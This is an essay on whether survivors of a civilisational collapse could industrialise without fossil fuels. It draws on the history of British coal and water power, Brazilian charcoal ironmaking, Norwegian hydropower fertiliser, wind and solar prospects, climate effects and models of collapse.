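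The 60% estimate could be too high because coalfield cities grew partly by drawing in people and business that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the equation counts that as growth due to coal. It could be too low because coal made iron and cloth cheaper in every city, and the equation puts that benefit in bₜ instead of attributing it to coal. The finding that coal mattered a great deal after 1750 seems solid. But the study compares cities near and far from coal on a continent that had it, so it cannot show what people on a continent without coal would have invented.

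The economic historians Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found what looks like the opposite for England, where closeness to coal does not predict which places industrialised. They measured industry rather than city size, and early textile machines needed little coal for power. They still think coal was vital, because centuries of cheap heat had given Britain an unmatched range of metalworking trades, which trained the people who could build machines.

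Countries that industrialised later also had trouble if fuel was expensive. Sofia Henriques and Paul Sharp found that Denmark, which had almost no coal, grew rich on dairying in the late nineteenth century, but its creameries ran on imported coal that ships could bring close to any farm. Portugal also had little coal, and its rivers were poorly suited to hydropower. Carrying imported coal inland cost too much, and the interior failed to industrialise before the Second World War.

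### Mills that ran on water

Britain's first cotton factories ran on rivers. The power a stream can give is

P = ηρgQh

where Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, h is the height it falls, ρ is the density of water, g is the strength of gravity, and η is the share of the energy that the mill captures. A stream of one cubic metre per second falling five metres gives about 20 kilowatts at an efficiency of 40%, or 26 horsepower. That is slightly more than an average steam engine of the early nineteenth century.

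In 1800, British cotton mills had 84 engines from Boulton & Watt, the leading maker, and around a thousand water wheels. Steam overtook water in the industry some time between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s. Malm (2013), in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, argues that steam replaced water even though water was cheaper. One modern estimate for 1840 is that a horsepower cost £59 with water and £86 with steam. Wheels also turned more smoothly than engines and broke down less often. Water was not scarce either, according to a 1983 study by Robert Gordon, which found that mills on eleven rivers in the textile districts used between 0.8% and 7.2% of the power available.

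Malm argues that mill owners chose steam because it gave them better control over workers. A good waterfall was often in an empty valley, so the owner had to build a village and persuade people to move there. If they went on strike, he could not easily replace them. A steam-powered factory in Manchester could replace a worker over a weekend. The ability to replace workers mattered more after 1824, when Parliament legalised trade unions and strikes spread through the cotton towns.

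He describes how the engineer Robert Thom built reservoirs and channels above Greenock in Scotland and offered mill sites with steady water power. Seven years later, about thirty sites were still empty. Manufacturers were building steam mills in Glasgow because it had trained workers, even though power there cost nearly seven times as much.

Malm is right that the price of power did not decide whether mill owners chose water or steam, but they were still comparing costs. In 1826, one anonymous spinner calculated that water saved £1 10s a year per horsepower, but that building a village and gathering a workforce cost more than this saving.

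Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024) corrected earlier estimates of available waterpower in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"*. They used detailed terrain maps, early rainfall records and a list of more than 20,000 mills, and left out high moorland, where people rarely built mills. They found that waterpower was scarce around Manchester. Textile mills were using 26% of the available power in the Mersey basin and about 40% on its main cotton river, the Irwell, and developing more becomes sharply more expensive at around those levels. On a few tributaries, running all the mills at once would have taken more power than the water could supply.

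Elsewhere, no county used more than 14%, and most used less than 2%. Jonell and colleagues calculate that in 1838 Britain's rivers could have met most of the textile industry's demand for power, including the part steam engines then supplied. So water could have driven the machines of the early Industrial Revolution, though in different places and with some labour problems.

It is less clear that water power could have kept up with industrial growth. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that historians have underestimated how widely British industry used steam, and that steam sustained the growth. Economics Observatory reports that steam supplied 90% of industrial horsepower by 1870, equal to the work of 43 million labourers. At its rate of 21 labourers to the horsepower, that is about two million horsepower. If the engines ran for sixty hours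 a week, their output averaged over the whole week was a little over half a gigawatt, close to what Britain's hydroelectric stations produce today. The rivers had enough energy, but much of it was in the Scottish Highlands, and nobody could use it in Lancashire until there were dams, turbines and electric cables.

New England developed water power further than Britain did. Lowell, in Massachusetts, grew up in the 1820s beside a ten-metre drop in the Merrimack River. By 1850, water from its canals drove about 320,000 spindles and nearly 10,000 looms, and its mills employed some 10,000 people. American furnaces smelted almost all their iron with charcoal until about 1840, so the early mills used very little coal even indirectly. Gordon found unused water power in New England as well.

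Lowell is probably the best evidence that a large factory town can grow without coal. It is weaker evidence that a society could invent one without coal, since the town's namesake, Francis Cabot Lowell, had studied power looms in Britain and rebuilt them from memory in the United States.

Water power eventually limited American industry too, by restricting where it could be located. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gaining Steam*, found that as steam became cheaper between 1850 and 1880, American milling grew faster in counties with little water power. This growth came from new firms that started with steam, while many old water mills closed without ever switching.

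Only about a tenth of English coal went to steam engines in 1800, according to an estimate that Soft Machines cites. Nearly all the rest heated homes, furnaces, kilns and salt pans. Without coal, people would have needed wood for that heat.

### How much woodland would have replaced the coal

Wrigley converted coal into woodland to show how far Britain had outgrown its land. By his reckoning, replacing England's coal with wood would have taken 13% of the country's land in 1750, 35% in 1800 and 150% in 1850. The calculation is easy to repeat:

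A = M × E / (Y × W) × f

- A is the area of woodland needed.
- M is the coal output, 50 million tonnes at the low end of the estimates for Britain in 1850.
- E is the heat in a tonne of coal, about 28 gigajoules (GJ).
- Y is the wood that a hectare grows each year, in tonnes of air-dried timber.
- W is the heat in a tonne of that timber, about 15 GJ.
- f is the fuel people need compared with 1850. It is 1 if they burn it just as wastefully.

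At 28 GJ per tonne, the 50 million tonnes of coal used in a year held 1.4 billion GJ. A hectare that grows four tonnes of wood a year supplies 60 GJ, so replacing the coal with wood would have taken 23.3 million hectares. The land area of Great Britain is about 23 million hectares, which would have left no land for farms or towns.

Four tonnes is a realistic yield, close to the 61 GJ per hectare that Clark and Jacks derive from modern records of English coppice (woodland cut back to the stump and left to regrow). Wrigley's figure works out at about 70 GJ. The German historian Rolf Peter Sieferle calculated that coal had freed an area as large as Britain by the 1820s, which implies a yield roughly half as high.

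| Wood grown per hectare each year | Fuel use as in 1850 | Half as much fuel | A quarter as much fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes (poor upland) | 203% of Britain | 101% | 51% |
| 4 tonnes (ordinary managed woodland) | 101% | 51% | 25% |
| 8 tonnes (good plantation) | 51% | 25% | 13% |
| 12 tonnes (best fast-growing crops on good soil) | 34% | 17% | 8% |

Halving the fuel is plausible. British homes burned about a third of the coal, mostly in open grates that sent most of the heat up the chimney. In 1767 Sweden, worried about its forests, commissioned a tiled stove that kept much more of the heat in the room. Ironworks could also save fuel. In 1828 the Glasgow engineer James Neilson found that heating the air before blowing it into a furnace cut the coal needed for a tonne of iron by well over half.

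The table leaves out that wood must be made into charcoal before iron furnaces can use it. A traditional kiln uses about five tonnes of wood to make one tonne of charcoal and wastes more than half the heat. Economics Observatory quotes Wrigley's estimate that Britain could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, even if woodland had covered half the country and all of it had gone to ironmaking. Britain made about 2.5 million tonnes in 1850.

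That estimate depends heavily on how much charcoal the furnaces use. By the late nineteenth century, Swedish furnaces needed only about a tonne of charcoal for each tonne of pig iron, the crude metal a furnace produces. At that rate, making 2.5 million tonnes would have taken 12.5 million tonnes of wood, or some 3 million hectares of forest, about 14% of Britain. Refining the pig iron into bars would have taken more wood. The forest would still have been enormous, but Britain's iron industry was supplying half the world in 1850.

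Population matters as much as yield. Great Britain had about 21 million people in 1850 and used about 2.4 tonnes of coal per person. Replacing that coal with wood would have taken 1.1 hectares of woodland each. Five million people living at the same standard would have needed about a quarter of the island. If a collapse left the world with 200 million people, matching the heat use of the British in 1850 would take some 220 million hectares, or around 6% of today's forests. Not all of them could live at that standard, because they would be spread out and wood is expensive to move. But the land shortage that Wrigley describes arises in a crowded country.

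Wrigley's figures for earlier years also suggest that Britain needed coal more to sustain industrial growth than to start it. In 1750, growing enough wood to replace England's coal would have taken 13% of its land, which would have been hard but possible. By 1800, when the figure was 35%, people had invented the spinning mule, Watt's engine and a new way of refining iron. Without coal, Britain's industry would have had to stop growing or find another source of energy at some point between 1750 and 1850. Wrigley thought 35% was already impractical, and he was probably right, since the country had nine million people to feed.

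### What one industrial revolution can show

Britain is a single case, so its use of coal is weak evidence that industry needs coal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that industry needs coal. If it does, the first industrial society was certain to use coal. If it doesn't, that society would probably still have used coal because it was cheap, say with a probability of 80%. Learning that Britain burned coal should then raise the person's estimate from 50% to about 56%.

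Rodriguez similarly argues that industrialisation was not necessarily unlikely just because it began independently only once. Farming began separately in several parts of the world because those places had little contact. By 1800, ships carried machines, books and mechanics everywhere, so other countries copied Britain before they could have industrialised by themselves.

Song China, between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, and its northern ironmasters were already burning coal. The Romans also burned coal in Britain. Neither society industrialised, which supports Wrigley's view that coal alone is not enough to cause industrial growth. The seventeenth-century Dutch are the closest case to a test of whether coal is necessary. They grew rich on peat and windmills, and their growth then stalled, as Wrigley would expect. But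 Mokyr points out that they could buy English coal by sea, so a lack of fuel is unlikely to be the whole reason. With so few cases, Rodriguez can only guess how long a second industrial revolution would take, and her range runs from centuries to many thousands of years.

Survivors would also know, unlike the British of 1700, that industrial growth is possible. British ironmasters spent decades learning to smelt with coal because impurities spoiled the iron, but anyone with a metallurgy textbook would know which impurities to look for. Allen's argument is strongest for the steam engine, but someone who starts with drawings of a good engine can skip the early, inefficient ones that only cheap coal made affordable.

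The saving is large enough to make wood a plausible alternative to coal again. A 100-horsepower engine that runs for 3,000 hours a year and burns 20 kilograms of coal per horsepower-hour would need 2,800 hectares of woodland to replace the coal. At one kilogram, it would need 140 hectares, the size of a large farm.

Survivors would still have to make the parts. A late nineteenth-century engine needs very accurately bored cylinders, and the early history of industry shows that people could not learn such work from drawings alone. Britain banned skilled mechanics from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, because it feared that foreigners would catch up. Foreigners did catch up, largely by hiring British workers. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, moved to what is now Belgium in 1799 and built its first modern wool-spinning machines.

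If Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda are right, Britain had skilled mechanics because coal had kept its forges and foundries cheap to run for centuries. Survivors might have books but no mechanics, and would have to train them from the beginning. Smiths, clockmakers and bell-founders worked with charcoal long before coal was common, so a few thousand hectares of woodland would keep many workshops going. But those workshops would need paying customers, who may be hard to find among poor and scattered farmers.

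## Industries that have run on wood, water and wind

Brazil's ironworks use charcoal to smelt about three times as much iron each year as Britain made in 1850. Norway made fertiliser from air, water and hydropower for most of the twentieth century. Both countries could buy machines from places that burned coal, so neither built its industry from nothing, but their factories are the best evidence of which processes work on a large scale without fossil fuel.

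### What carbon does in a blast furnace

A blast furnace is a tall shaft that workers fill from the top with layers of iron ore and fuel while blowers force hot air in near the bottom. The carbon in the fuel has four jobs. It burns, which heats the furnace. It also turns into carbon monoxide, which pulls the oxygen out of the ore:

C + O₂ → CO₂

CO₂ + C → 2CO

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

Some of the fuel's carbon dissolves in the iron and lowers its melting point from 1,538 °C to about 1,150 °C, so the metal runs out as a liquid. The fuel also holds up the load, because the ore softens and melts partway down the furnace. Below that point, only lumps of fuel support everything above, with gaps between them for gas to rise and iron to trickle through.

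Removing the oxygen takes at least 0.32 tonnes of carbon per tonne of iron, by the third equation, so electricity or sunlight could replace only part of the fuel unless hydrogen removed the oxygen instead.

Charcoal does the first three jobs as well as coke, the baked coal that most furnaces burn, and it contains hardly any of the sulphur that makes iron brittle. Rodriguez calls it superior to coal in several ways. But charcoal is weak and crumbles under a tall column of ore, and the dust blocks the gaps that gas has to flow through. Charcoal furnaces therefore have to be shorter than coke furnaces, and they make much less iron.

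Sinobras, which smelts with charcoal, made 143,000 tonnes of pig iron in 2025, or about 390 tonnes a day, according to company figures in Aço Brasil's *Anuário Estatístico 2026* (2026), the yearbook of Brazil's steel institute. The coke-fired works at Tubarão made 7 million tonnes with three furnaces, or about 6,400 tonnes a day from each. Small furnaces need more labour per tonne, but they would suit a small population and keep the haul from the woodland short.

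### Brazil's eucalyptus iron

Brazil made 7.6 million tonnes of pig iron with charcoal in 2023, 24% of the country's total, according to Ibá (2024), the association of Brazil's tree-planting companies. Brazil also produced 6.7 million tonnes of charcoal that year, more than any other country.

More recent figures cover only parts of the industry. Independent ironworks in Minas Gerais and Espírito Santo used 3.09 million tonnes of charcoal in 2025, 2% more than in 2024, according to O Papel's *Dados do setor florestal* (2026). The large steel companies that belong to Aço Brasil used another 1.5 million. At about 0.75 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron, a typical rate for Brazilian furnaces, this charcoal would make about 6 million tonnes of iron, not counting output from the independent furnaces in the north. The same large companies used 8.4 million tonnes of coking coal, so most of Brazil's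 steel still depends on coal.

The charcoal comes mainly from planted eucalyptus. *Métricas de carbono do eucalipto destinado à produção de carvão vegetal* (Alba, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) puts the area planted for charcoal in Minas Gerais at about a million hectares. Brazil has 7.7 million hectares of eucalyptus in all, mostly for paper pulp, according to IBGE, the national statistics agency.

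Alba and colleagues interviewed growers and forestry consultants about the plantations. Small growers cut the trees after seven years, let them sprout again from the stumps, and take three more harvests at six-year intervals before replanting. Over 25 years, a hectare yields 938 cubic metres of wood, an average of 37.5 a year. Medium-sized growers usually take two harvests in 14 years and average 29 a year. Brazil's farm confederation, CNA (2025), gives a national average of 35 to 40.

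At the researchers' density of 0.42 tonnes per cubic metre, these yields equal 12 to 16 tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year. Ordinary managed British woodland grows about four tonnes. If a kiln turns four tonnes of wood into one of charcoal, each tonne of pig iron takes three tonnes of wood. A hectare of Brazilian eucalyptus can then supply charcoal for nearly five tonnes of iron a year, compared with about 1.3 tonnes for a hectare of British woodland.

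Survivors could not count on the Brazilian yields, which depend on selected trees, fertiliser, lime, weedkiller and ant poison. The International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO, 2025) reports that yields from Latin American plantations have roughly tripled in thirty years. A third of today's Brazilian yield is four or five tonnes a hectare each year, about the same as ordinary British woodland. Natural forest in the region adds only 0.5 to 0.8 cubic metres a hectare each year, so people who only cut wild forest would run out of wood near the furnace within a few decades and would have to learn to plant trees.

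Brazilian growers also use a little diesel, which saves them a great deal of labour. Alba and colleagues estimate that growing and cutting a cubic metre of wood releases greenhouse gases equivalent to about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If all of that came from diesel, the diesel would contain about 2% of the energy in the wood. This excludes fuel for the lorries that carry the wood and the charcoal.

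Even if woodland yielded only four tonnes of wood a hectare, making iron would not take much land. Britain made about 120 kilograms of iron per person in 1850 and exported a lot of it. To match that output per person, a world of 200 million people would need some 18 million hectares of managed woodland, less than half a percent of today's forests. Turning the iron into steel and rolling it might double that area, but using scrap would reduce it substantially for the first few centuries.

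### From iron to steel, and other materials that need heat

Pig iron contains about 4% carbon, which makes it too brittle for beams, boilers or rails. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that blowing cold air through molten pig iron turns it into steel. The air burns off the carbon and silicon, which heats the metal to about 1,600 °C without any other fuel. Bessemer's early customers had trouble with the process because British iron contained too much phosphorus. The Swedish ironmaster Göran Göransson got it to work reliably in 1858 with purer iron smelted with charcoal. Aço Verde do Brasil, which also uses charcoal, made 452,000 tonnes of steel in 2025, according to Aço Brasil.

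Other heat-hungry industries vary more in how far they have got without fossil fuel:

| Material | Approximate temperature | Production without fossil fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Lime for mortar and Roman-style concrete | 900 °C | Wood-fired kilns since antiquity |
| Aluminium | 960 °C | Hydropower smelters since the 1880s, but their electrodes usually come from petroleum coke |
| Brick | 1,000 °C | Wood-fired kilns, still common in poor countries |
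| Glass | 1,100–1,500 °C | Wood-fired glasshouses across medieval Europe |
| Portland cement | 1,450 °C | Some kilns burn charcoal or farm waste, mostly alongside fossil fuel |
| Raw silicon | 2,000 °C | Arc furnaces in Brazil that run on hydropower and charcoal |

Of these industries, Portland cement has the weakest record of running on wood, water and wind. A society without it could use Roman-style concrete, which sets more slowly but was good enough for harbours and the dome of the Pantheon.

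### Fertiliser from a waterfall

Nitrogen fertiliser helps feed nearly half of humanity, and Norway was making it with hydropower more than a century ago. In 1902 the Norwegian engineer Sam Eyde bought the whole Rjukan waterfall, according to Norsk Hydro's *Energy history*. The next year he and the physicist Kristian Birkeland worked out how to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. They founded Norsk Hydro in 1905 and built factories at Notodden and Rjukan. The company's power station at Vemork, near Rjukan, was the largest in the world when it opened in 1911, at about 108 megawatts.

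Birkeland's furnace used magnets to spread an electric arc into a flaming disc at around 3,000 °C. When workers blew air through it, a few percent of the air turned into nitric oxide, which they had to cool quickly before it broke down again. The rest of the chemistry, as ChemistryViews describes it, needs no special conditions. The gas combines with more oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide, which dissolves in water to give nitric acid:

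N₂ + O₂ → 2NO

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

Hydro let the acid react with limestone to make calcium nitrate, which farmers could spread on their fields.

The process used about 65 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of nitrogen. The newer Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst. Most factories got their hydrogen from coal, but Hydro used its hydropower to split water. That route needs about 13 megawatt-hours per tonne of nitrogen, a fifth as much as the older process. Hydro's history page *1914* says the company bought a licence in 1927, started building by early 1928, and quadrupled its capacity as a result. According to the Norsk Industriarbeidermuseum at Vemork, work on the hydrogen plant there began in April 1928 and production started on 1 April 1929. By May, Hydro says, its new works on the coast at Herøya was ready for its first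 ammonia from Rjukan.

At its height, the hydrogen plant used more than 100 megawatts. That is enough for about 75,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, which would fertilise one and a half times Norway's farmland at 50 kilograms a hectare. Cheap oil and gas later made hydrogen from water uncompetitive, and the plant closed in 1971. The Herøya site has gone back to splitting water on a smaller scale. Danfoss, which supplied equipment, reports that a 24-megawatt plant opened there in June 2024 to replace some of the propane used as a raw material.

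Making all the world's nitrogen fertiliser this way would take about a third of the electricity hydropower now produces. Supplying 200 million people at today's use per head would take about 4 gigawatts of continuous power, or 20 gigawatts with Birkeland's arc. The arc might still be the better choice for survivors, because it needs no catalyst, no pure hydrogen and no vessels that hold 200 atmospheres. Hydro's engineers built the arc more than two decades before they made ammonia. Survivors could also use clover and manure, and put off making fertiliser until they had plenty of hydropower.

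### Electricity from streams and windmills

Before 1827, most water-powered factories used slow wooden wheels several metres across. The French engineer Benoît Fourneyron then built a small iron turbine for a forge in eastern France, where ironmasters still smelted with charcoal. In 1837 he installed a turbine only 30 centimetres across at a spinning mill in the Black Forest. It weighed about 18 kilograms, produced about 60 horsepower and turned about 2,300 times a minute, fast enough to drive a generator directly, although nobody had a useful generator until the 1870s.

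Rodriguez thinks survivors could reach this stage with rudimentary tools. She mentions that civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators from car alternators and other scrap. Survivors with no scrap would need magnets, copper wire and insulation for the wire. All three are old technologies, but winding a generator that doesn't burn out takes practice.

Windmills can also drive generators. According to Rodriguez, researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional mill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 6 kilowatts. By her figures, the average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy of all kinds each year, so the mill would support little more than one person at that standard. The same output could instead give a hundred households electric light, a radio and a shared workshop.

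The power in the wind is

P = ½ρAv³C

where ρ is the density of air, A is the area the sails sweep, v is the wind speed and C is the share of the energy that the mill captures. Because the speed is cubed, the site matters more than the machine. Denmark shows how far small wind power can go. By 1918 about 120 Danish villages and towns had electricity works with wind turbines, typically of 20 to 35 kilowatts, and together they supplied about 3% of the country's electricity.

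The Netherlands had about 10,000 windmills in the mid-nineteenth century. If each had produced 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, together they would have averaged 57 megawatts, roughly half of what the Vemork station could produce from one Norwegian waterfall. Windmills could light many villages, but a society that wanted fertiliser or aluminium would have to make them in the mountains or run power cables from there.

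The table shows how much land each source needs to match the electricity from that converted windmill. The figures are based on yields of four tonnes of wood or one tonne of grain per hectare.

| Source | Land for 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Stream with a five-metre fall | A channel and a pond |
| Traditional windmill | Less than 0.1 hectares, plus open ground around it |
| Solar panels in a sunny place | Less than 0.1 hectares |
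| Engine running on wood gas | 15 hectares of woodland |
| Good steam engine burning wood | 30 hectares of woodland |
| Engine running on grain alcohol | About 110 hectares of cropland |

These gaps are so large that a society without fossil fuel would want to make electricity from water and wind wherever it could and save its wood for furnaces and kilns.

### Whether charcoal iron could build the power stations

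The LessWrong commenters left open whether small charcoal furnaces could supply the metal for hydropower, but a rough estimate suggests they could. A 1-megawatt station on a 50-metre fall needs about 2.5 cubic metres of water a second. A steel pipe to carry it, 300 metres long and 1.2 metres wide with walls 7 millimetres thick, would weigh about 60 tonnes. The turbine, generator, gates and frame might bring the total to 100 tonnes.

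If each tonne of finished steel takes six tonnes of wood, the station needs 600 tonnes, a year's growth from 150 hectares. That wood contains about 9,000 gigajoules. At half its capacity on average, the station would produce almost 16,000 gigajoules of electricity a year, so within seven or eight months it would generate as much energy as the wood contained. A single furnace making 10,000 tonnes of iron a year, much smaller than Sinobras, could supply around a hundred such stations annually.

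The arithmetic doesn't include cement or copper, and the copper would have to come from scrap. It also doesn't include the skilled workers needed to roll the plate, bore the bearings and balance the turbine, who would probably be scarcer than iron.

### Wood gas on the road

A wood-gas generator heats wood in a closed drum with too little air for it to burn fully. The hot charcoal turns carbon dioxide and steam into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, as it does at the bottom of a blast furnace. After cooling and filtering, the gas can run an ordinary petrol engine, though with perhaps a third less power. By the usual estimates, Germany had about half a million wood-gas vehicles by the end of the Second World War and Sweden had more than 70,000. Finnish farmers ran several thousand tractors on wood gas.

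About three kilograms of wood replace a litre of petrol. A lorry that would burn 30 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres needs 18 tonnes of wood to cover 20,000 kilometres a year, which takes 4.5 hectares of woodland. Running it on grain alcohol would take about 23 hectares of cropland, enough to feed nearly 70 people.

Wartime drivers already had lorries, but survivors would eventually run out of usable ones. Rodriguez expects them to keep vehicles going for decades, but she points out that tyres need rubber, which grows in only a few tropical regions and takes some chemistry to make durable. Trains and boats do not need tyres. Switzerland, which had mountain rivers and hardly any coal, had electrified about three-quarters of its railway network by 1939, largely because the First World War had made coal scarce and expensive.

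### Why solar power would come late

Survivors would inherit billions of solar panels, which would wear out over time. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, reports Dartnell's estimate that a panel's output falls by about 1% a year. At that rate, a panel would give 61% of its original output after 50 years and 37% after a century. Many would fail sooner because water would get in through the seals or the wiring would corrode.

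To make a new panel, people have to go through a long series of steps:

1. They heat quartz with carbon in an arc furnace at about 2,000 °C, which gives silicon that is roughly 98 or 99% pure.
2. They turn the silicon into a gas by reacting it with hydrogen chloride, and distil the gas to remove impurities.
3. They deposit pure silicon from the gas onto hot rods, until fewer than about one atom in a million is something else.
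4. They melt the silicon, grow it into crystals and saw these into slices about as thick as a sheet of card.
5. They add traces of boron and phosphorus to create an electric field inside each slice, then print metal contacts on it and seal it under glass.

The hardest part of making silicon solar panels may be handling corrosive gases that catch fire in air and keeping everything clean enough, rather than supplying the energy, which was Dartnell's worry. The whole process might use 100 megawatt-hours per tonne of silicon, and a country with a few large hydropower stations could supply that. A tonne makes about 400 kilowatts of panels, which in a sunny place would produce that much energy in about two months. Bell Laboratories made the first useful silicon cell in 1954, after chemists and engineers had spent a decade purifying silicon and germanium for radar and transistors. Survivors would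 probably have running water turbines for generations before they made a good solar panel.

Concentrated sunlight is simpler but would not replace a blast furnace, mainly because it supplies too little heat, and only by day. The solar furnace at Odeillo in the French Pyrenees, finished around 1970, uses 63 movable mirrors and a curved reflector the size of an office building to reach more than 3,000 °C. But it delivers only about one megawatt, onto a spot less than a metre wide. In a year it could supply enough heat for at most a thousand tonnes of iron, less than 1% of what Sinobras makes. An iron furnace has to run day and night, because iron that sets inside can wreck it. Sunlight would be more useful for drying wood, boiling brine or perhaps burning lime, which can all stop at dusk.

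### The sceptics' reply

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, argues against this in Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*. One of his two main arguments is that electricity is badly suited to industrial heat, yet nearly every alternative to fossil fuel except burning plants produces electricity. He says a coil hot enough to melt steel would melt too. Arcs can get hotter, but he says they heat only small volumes, and only tungsten electrodes survive them. He grants that this may be oversimplified.

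It is wrong about arcs. Electric furnaces made 7.7 million tonnes of Brazil's steel in 2025, 23% of the total, according to Aço Brasil. Their graphite electrodes do burn away, but slowly. Brazil's steelmakers used 16,230 tonnes of them, about two kilograms for each tonne of electric steel. Birkeland's furnaces also ran arcs on an industrial scale more than a century ago. Since 1910, ironworks in Scandinavia have smelted ore in electric furnaces, at first using charcoal to remove the oxygen. This method needs only about half as much charcoal as a blast furnace. A fairer objection is that graphite electrodes are now made from petroleum coke and coal tar. Early experimenters made arcs with charcoal sticks, so survivors could probably make poorer electrodes from charcoal and wood tar, though no industry has done this on a large scale.

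Murphy also argues from history that nobody has built a sizeable hydroelectric dam, a wind turbine or a solar panel without getting most of the energy from fossil fuels, and that nearly every important invention since 1712 came from countries that burned coal. He thinks this makes it hard to argue that people would have got this far without fossil fuels, although he says nobody knows.

The facts about these industries are mostly right, but both have relied on other countries. The pipes, turbines and cement for Norway's power stations were made in a world economy that ran on coal. Norsk Hydro had French shareholders and sold fertiliser to both sides in the First World War. It later formed a partnership with the German company IG Farben, which took a quarter of its shares, and licensed IG Farben's ammonia process. Brazil's ironworks depend on foreign buyers. Argus, which reports commodity prices,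 puts Brazil's pig iron exports at 4.05 million tonnes in 2025, including 3.36 million to the United States, though some of that iron was made with coke rather than charcoal.

But coal was cheap by the time anyone needed a dam for electricity, so engineers would have used it whether or not they had to. The estimate for the 1-megawatt station is better evidence because it is based on the heat the work requires, not the fuel people used. Fourneyron's turbine is also evidence against Murphy's argument, since it came from a district of charcoal forges.

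His readers suggest that a lack of skill may be a bigger problem. One had searched a large university library for instructions on grinding a microscope lens. Modern books were written for people who knew the basics or had machines, and nineteenth-century books were more useful but still incomplete. Survivors with a library would have the same trouble with bearings, insulation and furnace linings, whereas Brazil and Norway could hire people who already knew how to make them.

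The difficulty for Brazil's steelmakers is growing enough wood to keep up with production, one of their representatives told a forestry conference, according to Wood Central's *A Tonne of Green Steel Uses Less Wood Than Pulp*. The representative said the answer is to plant on degraded land. Survivors would run short of people long before they ran short of degraded land.

### What a hotter climate would change

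Wood, water and wind all depend on the weather, so warming severe enough to help bring down a civilisation would also change the supply of all three for the survivors.

Farmers can switch to a different grain within a year as the climate changes, but an oak or pine planted today has to survive the climate of several decades from now. Eucalyptus is easier to adapt because growers cut it after six or seven years and can then switch varieties. Hard frost kills most kinds, so warming would let people grow it further from the equator. In places that are already hot, drought and fire would probably reduce yields by more than extra carbon dioxide raised them. Warming gives northern forests a longer growing season but also more fires and bark beetles. Survivors could make charcoal from the dead timber if they reached it before it rotted or burned.

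The power of a stream is proportional to its flow, and flow usually changes by a larger percentage than rainfall because soil and plants absorb some of the rain before it reaches the river. As a rule of thumb, 10% less rain means about 20% less water in the river. High latitudes and much of the wet tropics should get more rain, while the Mediterranean, southern Africa and the south-western United States should get less. More erratic rain would also do the most harm to the simplest stations, which have no reservoir, because they stop in a drought and a flood can wash them away.

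In 2001 a drought depleted Brazil's reservoirs, and the government made people cut their electricity use by about a fifth. Drought also slows the growth of the eucalyptus used to make charcoal, so a society that relied on hydropower and charcoal could lose both at once.

Wind should change less. Climate models generally project shifts of a few percent, and the direction often differs between models. Because the energy a windmill captures is proportional to the cube of wind speed, though, a 5% fall in speed would reduce it by 14%.

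Ironmaking would be dangerous for much of the year in a hot, wet climate, even if the trees grew well, because sweating cools furnace and kiln workers less when the air is humid.

Together, these changes favour places that are now cool, wet and mountainous, such as western Norway, British Columbia, southern Alaska and the South Island of New Zealand. They have forests and steep rivers, and most lie in the cool latitudes where crops should last longest. A shutdown of the Atlantic currents would make Norway much colder and probably drier, but it would affect the Pacific coasts much less.

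Such places have little farmland. Norway has about a million hectares. If all of it could grow grain, hand farming would feed about 3 million people, compared with England's population of roughly 5 million when the first practical steam engine started work in 1712. Fertiliser made with power from Norway's rivers would allow it to feed more.

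## Forecasts of collapse and models of recovery

A society can collapse even if farming continues. Crop models suggest that a world 3 or 4 °C warmer could still grow enough food for billions of people, but getting it to them at a price they can afford requires working markets and governments. Researchers who take climate-driven collapse seriously mostly worry that those markets and governments could fail.

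### From a bad harvest to a failed state

In the summer of 2010, heat and drought destroyed about a third of Russia's wheat, and in August the government banned grain exports to keep bread cheap at home. The world's wheat harvest fell by only about 5% that year, but the price had roughly doubled by February 2011, when Egypt, the largest importer, was in the middle of a revolution. Researchers still disagree about how much bread prices contributed to the revolution, since Egyptians had other reasons to want a new government after thirty years of Hosni Mubarak.

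Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, tried to map the links of this kind that researchers have tested with modern data. No modern society has collapsed in the way ancient ones did, so they looked for studies of things that would accompany a collapse. They reviewed about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 or later. Twenty dealt with deaths in conflict, twelve with emigration and nine with starvation.

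The researchers drew a diagram of causes and effects for each study, then merged the diagrams, which reduced about 950 variables to 39 and 1,150 links to 105. In outline, the merged diagram starts with warming, which brings drought, floods and crop disease. These cut a country's harvest. The country tries to import more, but other countries may not sell. Prices rise and poor households eat less, until some people starve, leave or fight. Fighting keeps farmers from their fields. Refugees need food and water wherever they settle, which can start the same sequence there.

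The 32,000 feedback loops that software counted in the merged diagram are less alarming than they sound. A loop is any route along the links that returns to its starting point, and even a modest network can have a huge number of them. Some loops dampen a shock, as when high prices lead farmers to plant more. The diagram also doesn't show how strong or fast the effects are, so nobody can tell from it whether losing a tenth of the harvest would bring down a government or only raise the price of bread. Where studies disagreed about the direction of an effect, the researchers used the direction with the most support, so the diagram doesn't show the disagreement.

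Richards and colleagues note that scientists know how little food a person can survive on, but not how much hunger it takes before people fight or leave. They also note that none of the 41 studies connects starvation, conflict or emigration to collapse itself.

A few models do produce a collapse. The best known is World3, which Donella Meadows and colleagues used for *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. It treats the world as a single unit, without countries, trade or war. Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023) simulated its runaway-warming scenario in more detail and got about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100. They simulated warming of more than 8 °C, so the result is a poor guide to a world that warms by 2.7 °C.

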